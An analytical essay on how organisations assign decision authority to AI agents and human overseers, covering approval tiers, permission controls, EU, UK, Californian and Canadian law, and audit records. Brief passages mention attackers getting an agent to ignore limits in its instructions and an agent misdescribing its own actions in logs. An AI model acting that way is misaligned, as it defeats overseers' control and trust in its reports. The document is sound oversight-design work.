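A list of decisions written in advance would miss the unusual behaviour, since the delivery route needs approval only because of what the agent did with it. The system should refuse the action by default if the approver is unreachable or if no approval policy covers what the agent is trying to do.

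If the list is read literally, every payment goes to a person. Elsewhere, IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount, which the company has to choose. The framework gives no formula for setting that amount, but the break-even calculation for a review could provide one.

One of the framework's cases is Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that gave its internal IT tickets to an agent. It first scored every type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores sorted the tickets into three tiers:

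| Share of tickets | Examples | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes a fix and the user confirms it; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | People only |

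Most of this is sensible, and the audits give Dayos a chance to find errors in the tickets that no engineer sees. But the categories can overlap. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible and puts them in the lowest tier, but puts permission modifications in the highest. Giving a colleague access to a folder is arguably both an access request and a permission modification, and revoking the access later won't recover files that the colleague has already copied. Another problem is that the agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so it helps to rate the risk of its own work. The published case includes the savings on software licences ($121,000 a year) but no error rates.

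### Would two people choose the same box?

Neither framework reports a test of whether two people would rate the same decision alike. If two managers agree on the ambiguity of 80% of decisions and on the risk of 80%, and the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, they will put only 64% of decisions in the same box.

Evidence from other kinds of risk rating is mixed. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* reports low to moderate agreement among ten accident investigators who rated 12 real aviation events. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. A one-level difference is tolerable on a four-level scale, but on the matrix's two-level scales it separates low from high.

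Personal attitudes also affect how much freedom people would give an agent. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, then placed the answers on a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation. In 74% of the answers, the developer kept the final approval or gave AI an even smaller role. The type of work, the developers' feelings about it, and their experience and attitudes together explained 7% of the variation. Accounting for differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. People with a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. These were preferences, not risk ratings, but a company that lets each team leader fill in the matrix should expect the entries to partly reflect the leaders' temperaments.

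The most encouraging result on agreement between raters comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents. Eight raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into a severity band. The bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. Concrete wording also seems to help raters agree. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists from several institutions scored possible failures in radiotherapy, and their scores moved closer together after they rewrote the failures as specific scenarios.

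The manufacturer could therefore ask its managers about the kind of checkable facts that suit payment routing, such as whether the amount exceeds $10,000, and use a fixed rule to choose the box. It should avoid asking them whether a decision is "high-risk". Two people could answer the questions separately for a sample of decisions. If their answers differ, the stricter treatment should apply until they find out why.

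A fixed rule makes ratings repeatable, but they can still be wrong. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) cites a proof that a matrix built on ranked categories can't be fully consistent with the actual risks. In a good matrix, small changes in the inputs shouldn't move an item from the lowest class to the highest. A two-by-two grid fails this condition near its centre, where slightly higher estimates of ambiguity and risk turn a routine decision into a strategic one.

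### Owners and permissions

One New Zealand deploys no agent without a named business owner, who is accountable for its outcomes and for improving it. The chief financial officer (CFO) owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader working inside the AI and data team built it and looked after it day to day. The accountable person therefore knows what a wrong reconciliation would cost. But the CFO may know only what the finance leader passes on about the agent, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. An accountable owner needs enough time and information to notice when the agent's mandate should change.

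IMDA divides responsibility among more groups. Senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for and which data the agents may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set baseline protections and try to break them, and users follow the policies and report faults. Contracts should define outside vendors' responsibilities, and if they leave gaps, the company should reconsider the deployment. With so many groups involved, each could assume that another is in charge. PwC Singapore avoids this in its system for drafting internal reports by adding a "use case owner", who remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring that people oversee the system.

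Naming an owner may also narrow agents' mandates. In the Microsoft survey, Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work, even subject to their approval. This is a correlation in one company, but it fits common sense.

The owner's limits are unreliable if they exist only in the agent's instructions, because the agent may misread them or an attacker may get it to ignore them. IMDA prefers access controls that make a forbidden tool unavailable. Its strictest example is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to the sum of base salaries plus a margin.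 Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs anything outside it. If base salaries were $2 million and the margin were 3%, the agent could transfer at most $2.06 million. The ceiling would not stop the agent from swapping two employees' pay, so the company also needs a check on the amount each employee receives.

Under the framework, people also shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This rule works less well when one agent serves several people. If the manufacturer's agent acted for the engineer when requesting parts and for the finance officer when paying for them, it would combine two roles that no employee may combine, even though neither person had exceeded their authority. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle agents well when they act for several users with different permissions. Until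 those systems improve, separate agents with separate credentials are safer.

Permissions also leave open how independently an agent works within them. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, meaning the decisions an agent is allowed to make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. They calculate a score for autonomy from the agent's activity. If an agent has *N* tasks, created *N*ᵢ of them itself and consulted someone about *N*꜀ of them, its score is

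*w*₁ × *N*ᵢ/*N* + *w*₂ × (1 − *N*꜀/*N*),

where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that created 30 of its 40 tasks and asked about 10 scores 0.75. But an agent that only follows orders and never asks anyone scores 0.5, and so does an agent that plans all its own work and asks about every task. These two need very different oversight, so a company would learn more by tracking the two rates separately. The score also ignores the stakes. An agent that asks about 39 stationery orders but not about a $400,000 machine would look cautious.

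The researchers tested the score in 240 simulated runs of a supply chain game. More autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, but had no clear relationship with costs for the factory or the wholesaler. The simulated user approved every request, so the runs didn't measure the value of consulting someone who might refuse. The consultation rate could still be a useful warning sign. If an agent that used to consult someone on about a quarter of its tasks now does so on about one in twenty, its owner should find out why, even if its permissions haven't changed.

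### When the documents are wrong

All this work starts from policies, charts and permission tables that may not match how the organisation makes decisions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that an agent inherits the errors in whichever record its developers used. People usually work around such errors without thinking.

The paper's example is a consumer goods company that sells in several countries. Under its policy, a country manager can approve discounts of up to 10%, the regional director must approve larger ones, and finance must also approve those above 25%. In practice, the sales teams still take difficult cases to the previous director, who has moved to another job and no longer has authority over prices. Managers approve urgent deals by phone or email and record them in the system afterwards. The software still lists the previous director, so it would block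 the new one from approving anything.

Even the word "discount" is ambiguous, because Sales measures it against the list price and Finance against the invoice price after standard terms. Suppose a product has a list price of $100 and a normal invoice price of $95. A further $9.80 off is a 9.8% discount to Sales and a 10.3% discount to Finance. Whether the regional director has to approve it depends on which definition the developers gave the agent.

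Shariff constructed this example and has no data on how common or harmful such mismatches are. The argument is still persuasive because each error is ordinary and an agent would have no reason to suspect it. The assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* had a similar problem. They disagreed mostly about controls that were described in the documentation but could not be confirmed from inspectable evidence.

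Shariff proposes measuring the gap by comparing the recorded approver of past decisions with the person who seems, from the correspondence, to have made them. The company would also map who communicates with whom and ask staff whom they would actually consult. Mapping communications raises privacy problems and may require talks with employee representatives. Three people would have to sign off on the result before it counted: someone from the business to confirm that the policy is current, an engineer to confirm that the records are complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk to confirm that the planned use is proportionate. Nobody has tested these methods yet, but comparing approvers takes little enough work to try before an agent goes live. The manufacturer could check fifty large orders from the past year to find out who chose the supplier.

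The right response to a mismatch depends on its cause. The previous director may know the customers best, and should then get a formal role in pricing. But the previous director may instead be doing favours for old clients. In that case, the policy is right and the sales teams need to follow it, and an agent trained to copy past approvals would continue the favours.

Whoever sets the agent's goals, its permitted actions and the records it consults can also change many decisions at once, a new kind of authority that old charts don't record. Shariff recommends treating this authority as a separate decision right, subject to audit by someone outside the technology department. At the manufacturer, a developer who raises the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $50,000 would be exercising this right.

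## Decisions the law reserves for people

Before a company assigns decisions to AI agents, it has to exclude those that the law reserves for people. Most of the relevant laws set conditions on an AI system's decisions rather than forbidding them. They require a person to take a real part in the decision, to be able to overrule the system, or to be available afterwards to anyone who objects. For company boards and ministries, however, the law restricts who can hold office.

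The conditions also cover only some decisions. Almost none apply to the manufacturer's payment for machine parts, because they protect individuals and the supplier is a company. They matter when an agent helps decide whether someone gets a loan, a job or a home.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law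 that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid the restriction on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone sign off on them. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule still harder to avoid in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

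The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. The third condition was met because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' applications "in almost all cases". Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, because the lenders drew strongly on it. On a narrower reading, scoring would have counted as preparation and escaped Article 22. The applicant could then have got no explanation from SCHUFA or from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company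 can break it even if no applicant complains.

As a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks used it. A score that a bank treats as one item among many may not count as one. The case also involved two companies, whereas a bank that runs its own agent can explain the agent's output itself, so the worry about a gap in protection is weaker. But the reasoning about effects applies no matter who owns the software. If a bank's officers refuse nearly everyone the agent recommends refusing, Article 22 may still apply even though the officers sign the decisions.

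### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, regulates the arrangements around the human more than any single decision. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

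- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

None of this requires anyone to approve every output. The Act prescribes a particular approval step only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a list of names. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

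The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial law. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies in practice treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart may show that the people assigned to oversight have authority, but it doesn't show that they have the competence or support the article requires.

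The provision on automation bias may prove the weakest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on the companies that build AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of it. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank using the software decides how many files each officer gets.

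None of these duties applies yet. Those for uses such as lending and hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national supervision. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Omnibus because it delayed the duties but changed little of substance. That is a fair description of Articles 14 and 26, whose requirements for overseers are the same as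 before.

If a private lender's system goes into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Ordinary scoring software can run unchanged for years, so the exemption could be very valuable to lenders that buy early. Agents change more often, and it may be hard to tell when a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant design change.

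### The Californian and British tests

California has the most concrete definition of a human's part in a decision. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* describes what counts as involvement. The human reviewer must:

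1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review the output together with other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

If any of these is missing, the business is using automated decision-making technology. For significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, it must give consumers certain notices and rights. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. According to National Law Review, relatively senior people will probably do the reviewing, since junior staff often can't change a decision.

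An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The agency narrowed it to focus on riskier uses and simplify compliance. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that this leaves out tools that assist people, although research shows people tend to over-rely on them. The second condition partly addresses the objection, because someone who reads only the recommendation doesn't meet it. But the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the condition, and it has an interest in finding that they do. The rules may also cover fewer loans than they appear to, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal financial privacy law.

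In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was the product of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can add detail by regulation. California has three conditions that a company can go through with its reviewers, but a British company has to judge for itself whether human involvement is meaningful, and a regulator or court may disagree.

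That judgement matters less in the UK than in the EU, however. The UK now generally allows significant decisions without human involvement if the organisation informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If a loan officer turns out to be merely approving the system's decisions, a British lender must give the applicant these safeguards, while a German lender has broken the law unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

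### One loan officer, 200 recommendations a day

Suppose a bank's agent reads loan applications and recommends a decision on each, and an officer accepts or changes 200 recommendations a day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 2 minutes 24 seconds for each. She understands the agent's output, can open the applicant's full file and can overrule the agent without asking anyone. The table assumes that each law applies to her loans.

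| Rule | What matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | How strongly refusals depend on the agent's recommendation | If nearly all refusals follow it, the recommendation may itself be the decision |
| California | Whether she analyses anything besides the recommendation | She fails on every file where she doesn't |
| UK | Whether her involvement is meaningful, considering how much profiling decided | Doubtful for files she only skims |
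| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Whether the bank gives her the competence, training, authority and support she needs | She has the authority, but the workload makes the support doubtful |

The timing alone doesn't settle the matter, because an application from a salaried customer with no debts may need only a minute, and none of these laws sets a minimum. The bank would learn more by checking how often the officer overturns the agent's recommended refusals. If the agent recommends refusing 60 of the 200 applications each day, that makes 1,200 in 20 working days. If the officer overturns six of them, she has followed the agent on 99.5%, which looks a lot like the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment.

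The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officer isn't reading, since she would also agree often with a very good agent. To find out whether she is reading, the bank could plant errors among the recommendations and record which documents she opens. It should also look at what happens when she disagrees. If she has to write a page to justify each override and her manager tracks how long she takes, she may have less authority than her job description suggests.

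The bank could also let the agent grant the 140 loans it recommends granting, which would give the officer eight minutes for each of the 60 proposed refusals. The 140 approvals would then be automated decisions, and the bank would have to treat them as such. In the EU that means finding an exception, and the one for decisions "necessary" for a contract requires more than convenience. The bank would also need another protection against bad loans, such as a limit on the amount the agent can lend. But the officer would have a real chance to correct the decisions that hurt applicants most, and the bank would no longer have to pretend that she had considered the rest.

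### Directors and ministers

Delaware, where many of the largest US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. An agent therefore can't hold a board seat, vote as a director or count toward a quorum. The board can still delegate a lot of work, because section 141 of Delaware's corporation law lets the directors either manage the company's business themselves or direct others who do. A board can let its officers run purchasing, and the officers can let an agent pay the invoices. Some acts stay with the board. In a merger, for instance, an agent may value the other company and draft the agreement, but the directors have to adopt a resolution approving the agreement.

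Relying on an agent is riskier than delegating routine work to it. The same section protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees. It also protects those who rely in good faith on an outside adviser, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. Its drafters had human advisers in mind, so a director who relies on a finance chief who has checked an agent's analysis has a stronger claim to protection than one who relies on the analysis directly.

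Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. A board that approved a takeover after reading an agent's one-page summary would be open to the same criticism. Delaware has since allowed companies to shield directors from damages for this kind of carelessness, so directors may face less personal risk than they did in 1985.

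Some organisations have nevertheless announced AI "members". In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent voting member of its board. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons on a board. Unless a separate law gives SKAI a seat, it is safest to regard it as an adviser whose "vote" the human directors may record and follow.

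Such a system can still have a lot of influence. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL had joined its board. The program had no legal seat, but the firm's partners reportedly agreed not to make investments that it didn't support. That amounts to a veto, which most directors don't have. A Delaware board that bound itself this way might face the argument that its members had given up their duty to use their own judgement.

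In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to sit in parliament to become ministers, which excludes software. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Rama therefore has the legal power, and Diella does whatever tasks officials give it. If officials award every contract to the bidder that Diella ranks first, Diella has real authority over the tenders, but a losing bidder would still have to complain about the public body that signed the contract.

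### What a required human is good for

The most influential critique of these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. The policies depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't. If that is right, adding a person makes a faulty system look safe without making it safe, so an agency can adopt a tool that it might otherwise have had to abandon. When the tool causes harm, the vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

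Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. By this standard, a bank whose loan officers each review 200 files a day would have to show that they catch errors, not just state that they review every loan.

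Defenders of a required human can reply that the person does more than catch errors. If a bank refuses an applicant because of an outdated income figure, the applicant needs to reach someone who can listen, look at a payslip and change the decision. The GDPR's right to human intervention serves this purpose. California's rules also encourage it. When the agency revised its draft, the law firm Freshfields explained that a business need not let consumers opt out of automated decisions if it designates a human reviewer and allows appeals. A named person can also explain the decision to a court.

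Green's evidence is mainly a case against review before the decision, and the reply to it is strongest for review afterwards. If three of the 60 refused applicants appeal each day, a reviewer can spend half an hour on each case and finish in 90 minutes. Applicants who appeal also bring information that the agent may never have had. But they may not be the ones the agent wrongly refused. Some people who were wrongly refused won't know there was an error, and others won't have the energy to fight it. Appeals are therefore a poor measure of how often the agent is wrong.

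The charge of shifting blame depends more on whom the organisation names as responsible. The loan officer can reverse a refusal, but she can't retrain the agent, reduce the number of files or take the product off the market. If the bank names only her as responsible for the decision, it shifts blame in the way Green warned about. The applicant needs someone like her to appeal to, but the agent's accountable owner should have to answer for mistakes that keep recurring.

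## Telling staff, regulators and the public who decides

A loan applicant can't contest an agent's mistake without knowing that an agent took part. The bank's staff and auditors also need to know about the agent, but they need different details.

Colleagues need to know what an agent may do before they act on its requests, and whom to ask when it does something odd. Auditors and regulators usually review a decision after it has been carried out, and want to see who proposed, approved and executed it. An affected person needs to know that an agent was involved, the main reasons for the decision and how to reach someone who can change the result. A single document is unlikely to suit everyone, because the full log an auditor needs would be too detailed for a letter to an affected person.

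### An entry and an identity for each agent

Many companies already keep a register of delegated authority, which lists who may commit the company to what, and up to what amount. Agents can go in the same register. The manufacturer's entry for its payment agent might state that the agent may pay invoices of up to $10,000 if they match an order and a receiving report, but may not add suppliers or change bank details. The entry might also name the head of accounts payable as owner and expire on 30 June, so that someone has to review the agent's authority. The company should also compare the entry with the agent's permissions in the payment system from time to time.

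The register won't help an auditor much if the logs don't distinguish the agent's actions from those of the person it works for. Employees often give agents their own passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If an agent uses the finance officer's password to pay the wrong supplier, the log shows that she paid it, and neither she nor the company can prove whether she did.

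NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The log could then attribute an action to "payment agent 7, acting for the finance officer". It also warns against permanent access keys, since anyone who obtains one can use it. Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions are safer, and existing standards already support them. One such standard is OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give software limited access without sharing a password. Customers' agents are harder to handle because a bank may be unable to distinguish a customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password.

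NIST's formal work on the subject is at an early stage. A draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), opened the discussion in February. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and still invites more. Companies therefore have no finished NIST guide to follow, but they don't need one to stop agents from sharing people's accounts.

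A separate identity shows which agent acted, but not whether it was allowed to. Payment agent 7 can log in correctly and still pay an invoice that its mandate doesn't cover, so the record of each decision should point to the relevant entry in the register.

### A record of one decision

Suppose the bank's agent recommends refusing a loan and the officer agrees. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
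|---|---|
| Decision | Application 48213, personal loan of $15,000, refused |
| Proposed by | Lending agent 4, software version 3.2, 3 November, 10:41:07 |
| Authority | Register entry 17: may recommend a refusal, may not issue one |
| Evidence used | Application form, credit report of 2 November, income figure from March 2025 |
| Reason given | Repayments would take 43% of income; the bank's limit is 40% |
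| Approved by | Loan officer 112, 10:42:20 |
| Review | File open for 48 seconds; officer opened the agent's summary but not the payslips |
| Changes to the proposal | None |
| Executed by | Letter system, 10:43:02 |
| Accountable owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Notice to applicant | Letter names the agent's role, the main reason and the appeals desk |
| Later events | Appeal on 12 November with a new payslip; loan granted on 14 November |

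The software that ran each step should fill in as much of this as possible, because an agent that misread the application may also misdescribe what it did, and an officer who skimmed the file has a reason not to mention it. The version number matters because the bank may replace the model before anyone complains. The last row lets the bank look for other refusals that relied on old income figures.

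Most of the record is for auditors. The applicant's letter needs only the decision, the agent's role, the reason, the appeals desk and the date of the income figure. Without that date, the applicant might not realise that a new payslip could change the outcome.

### What "a human approved this" leaves out

Without the rows on the review and the changes, the record would show only that an agent proposed the refusal and an officer approved it. That record would look the same if she had spent fifteen minutes on the file and phoned the applicant.

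Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,200 recommended refusals in a month are wrong. Officers read half the files carefully and skim the rest, with 50 wrong recommendations in each half. They miss 10% of the wrong recommendations when they read carefully and 90% when they skim. They never overturn a correct one.

| Type of review | Refusals approved | Wrong ones among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
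| Careful | 555 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Skimmed | 595 | 45 | 7.6% |
| All files marked "approved by a human" | 1,150 | 50 | 4.3% |

An auditor who knows only that a human approved each refusal has to sample from all 1,150. If the auditor can also identify the files that were skimmed, they will find mistakes about eight times as often in those as in the others. From the approval alone, the auditor can learn whom to question and who had the power to say no, but almost nothing about whether anyone checked the agent's reasoning.

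Organisations can also mistake automated decisions for human ones. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to give a national rate, but they show that decisions can be wrongly labelled as human even when nobody means to mislead.

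Review time is an imperfect measure because a file may stay open while the officer is away from the desk. If managers set a minimum of three minutes, officers will learn to wait three minutes. A record of changes has a similar weakness, since someone can fix a comma just to have a change recorded. These data work better for choosing which files to audit than for judging an individual officer. The bank should also tell its staff that it collects these data.

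### The price of admitting it

Much of what agents do never passes through a system that logs it. For example, a manager may ask an agent to draft a performance review and then send the text under their own name. In such cases, the agent's role is recorded only if people disclose it, and disclosure has drawbacks.

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on how disclosing the use of AI affects trust, covering work from communication to analysis and art. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and rewording the disclosure didn't remove the effect. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

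This creates an incentive to hide. Call the trust lost by disclosing *d*, the larger loss from exposure *x* and the probability of exposure *p*. Keeping quiet costs *px* on average, so it pays whenever

*p* < *d*/*x*.

If being found out damages trust twice as much as disclosure does, a person who cares only about being trusted will disclose only if the chance of being found out is above 50%. That chance is probably much lower for a paragraph in an internal memo.

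The experiments measured trust, not the quality of the work. Some of the lost trust may be reasonable if using AI suggests that someone put in less effort or understands the result less well. The experiments also don't show how a loan applicant would react to a notice about an agent that the bank uses for all applicants.

A company can weaken the incentive by logging agents' contributions automatically, which raises *p* and stops honest employees from looking worse than silent ones. But logging may also push some people towards private accounts that the company can't see. Punishing employees who admit using agents while failing to notice those who don't would make this worse. The same problem supports a legal duty for banks to disclose, since a bank that volunteers the information could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

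### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has one of the most detailed public schemes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning official decisions affecting a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes pilots that affect real clients and systems that only show the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the definition may extend to AI agents that delegate or transact.

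Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The April 2023 text of the directive attaches these requirements to them:

| Level | Likely effects | Score | Who may make the decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | 0–25% | The system alone | Nobody specified |
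| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | 26–50% | The system alone | Nobody specified |
| III | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At levels III and IV, people must also take part at specific points before the final decision. The approvals in the last column apply to operating the system, not to individual decisions, so the Treasury Board could approve a level IV system once and never review any cases.

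The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to increase transparency, strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule on human decisions at the top two levels and proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the lower two. It also proposed that departments:

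- document complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which people override the system;
- tell clients, when a system above level I contributes to a refusal, which factors mattered most and how officers used the output;
- send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive before it goes live.

The second proposal comes closest to explaining what the human did, which "a human approved this" leaves out. An officer would have to be able to describe what they did with the recommendation, and "I agreed with it" would look inadequate in a letter. But the draft set no minimum for the review itself, so a department could comply with a standard paragraph.

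### How the score can remove a human

The levels depend heavily on the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 60 of the mitigation points (80%) can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims scores 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum. That puts it at level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns 60 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to level II, where it can refuse claims by itself. Any system with a risk score between about 51% and 59% can drop from level III to level II in the same way.

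Some of the mitigation questions cover safeguards that make mistakes less likely or easier to correct, such as data checks and an appeals process, while others cover consultation and documentation. It seems odd that a department can use consultation and documentation to drop the human decision, especially since a refused claimant loses the same money either way.

Another weakness of the instructions is that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means a department that knows little about a vendor's software can end up with a lower level than one that has investigated it. Treating unknown risks as high would give departments a reason to investigate them.

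Publishing the assessment provides some protection because outsiders can challenge the answers. Departments must complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final version on the government's open data portal. Under the 2023 text, they must also publish the findings of expert reviews for systems above level I, along with information on how well each system meets its objectives.

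### Who complies

Evidence of compliance is patchy. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the public collection held only 18 impact assessments in April 2024, while researchers had found hundreds of government initiatives that used AI. The gap may indicate non-compliance, but it isn't a compliance rate, because many of those initiatives may not have involved administrative decisions. The directive also doesn't cover some large users, including the Canada Revenue Agency. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for AI risk management in Canada, so older counts may not reflect current compliance.

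The government launched a public register of AI systems in November 2025, which should have made the rate easier to calculate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About 39% of the systems, or roughly 160, were in production. Officials had assembled the register from existing documents, so a department missing from it may use no AI or may not have produced the right paperwork.

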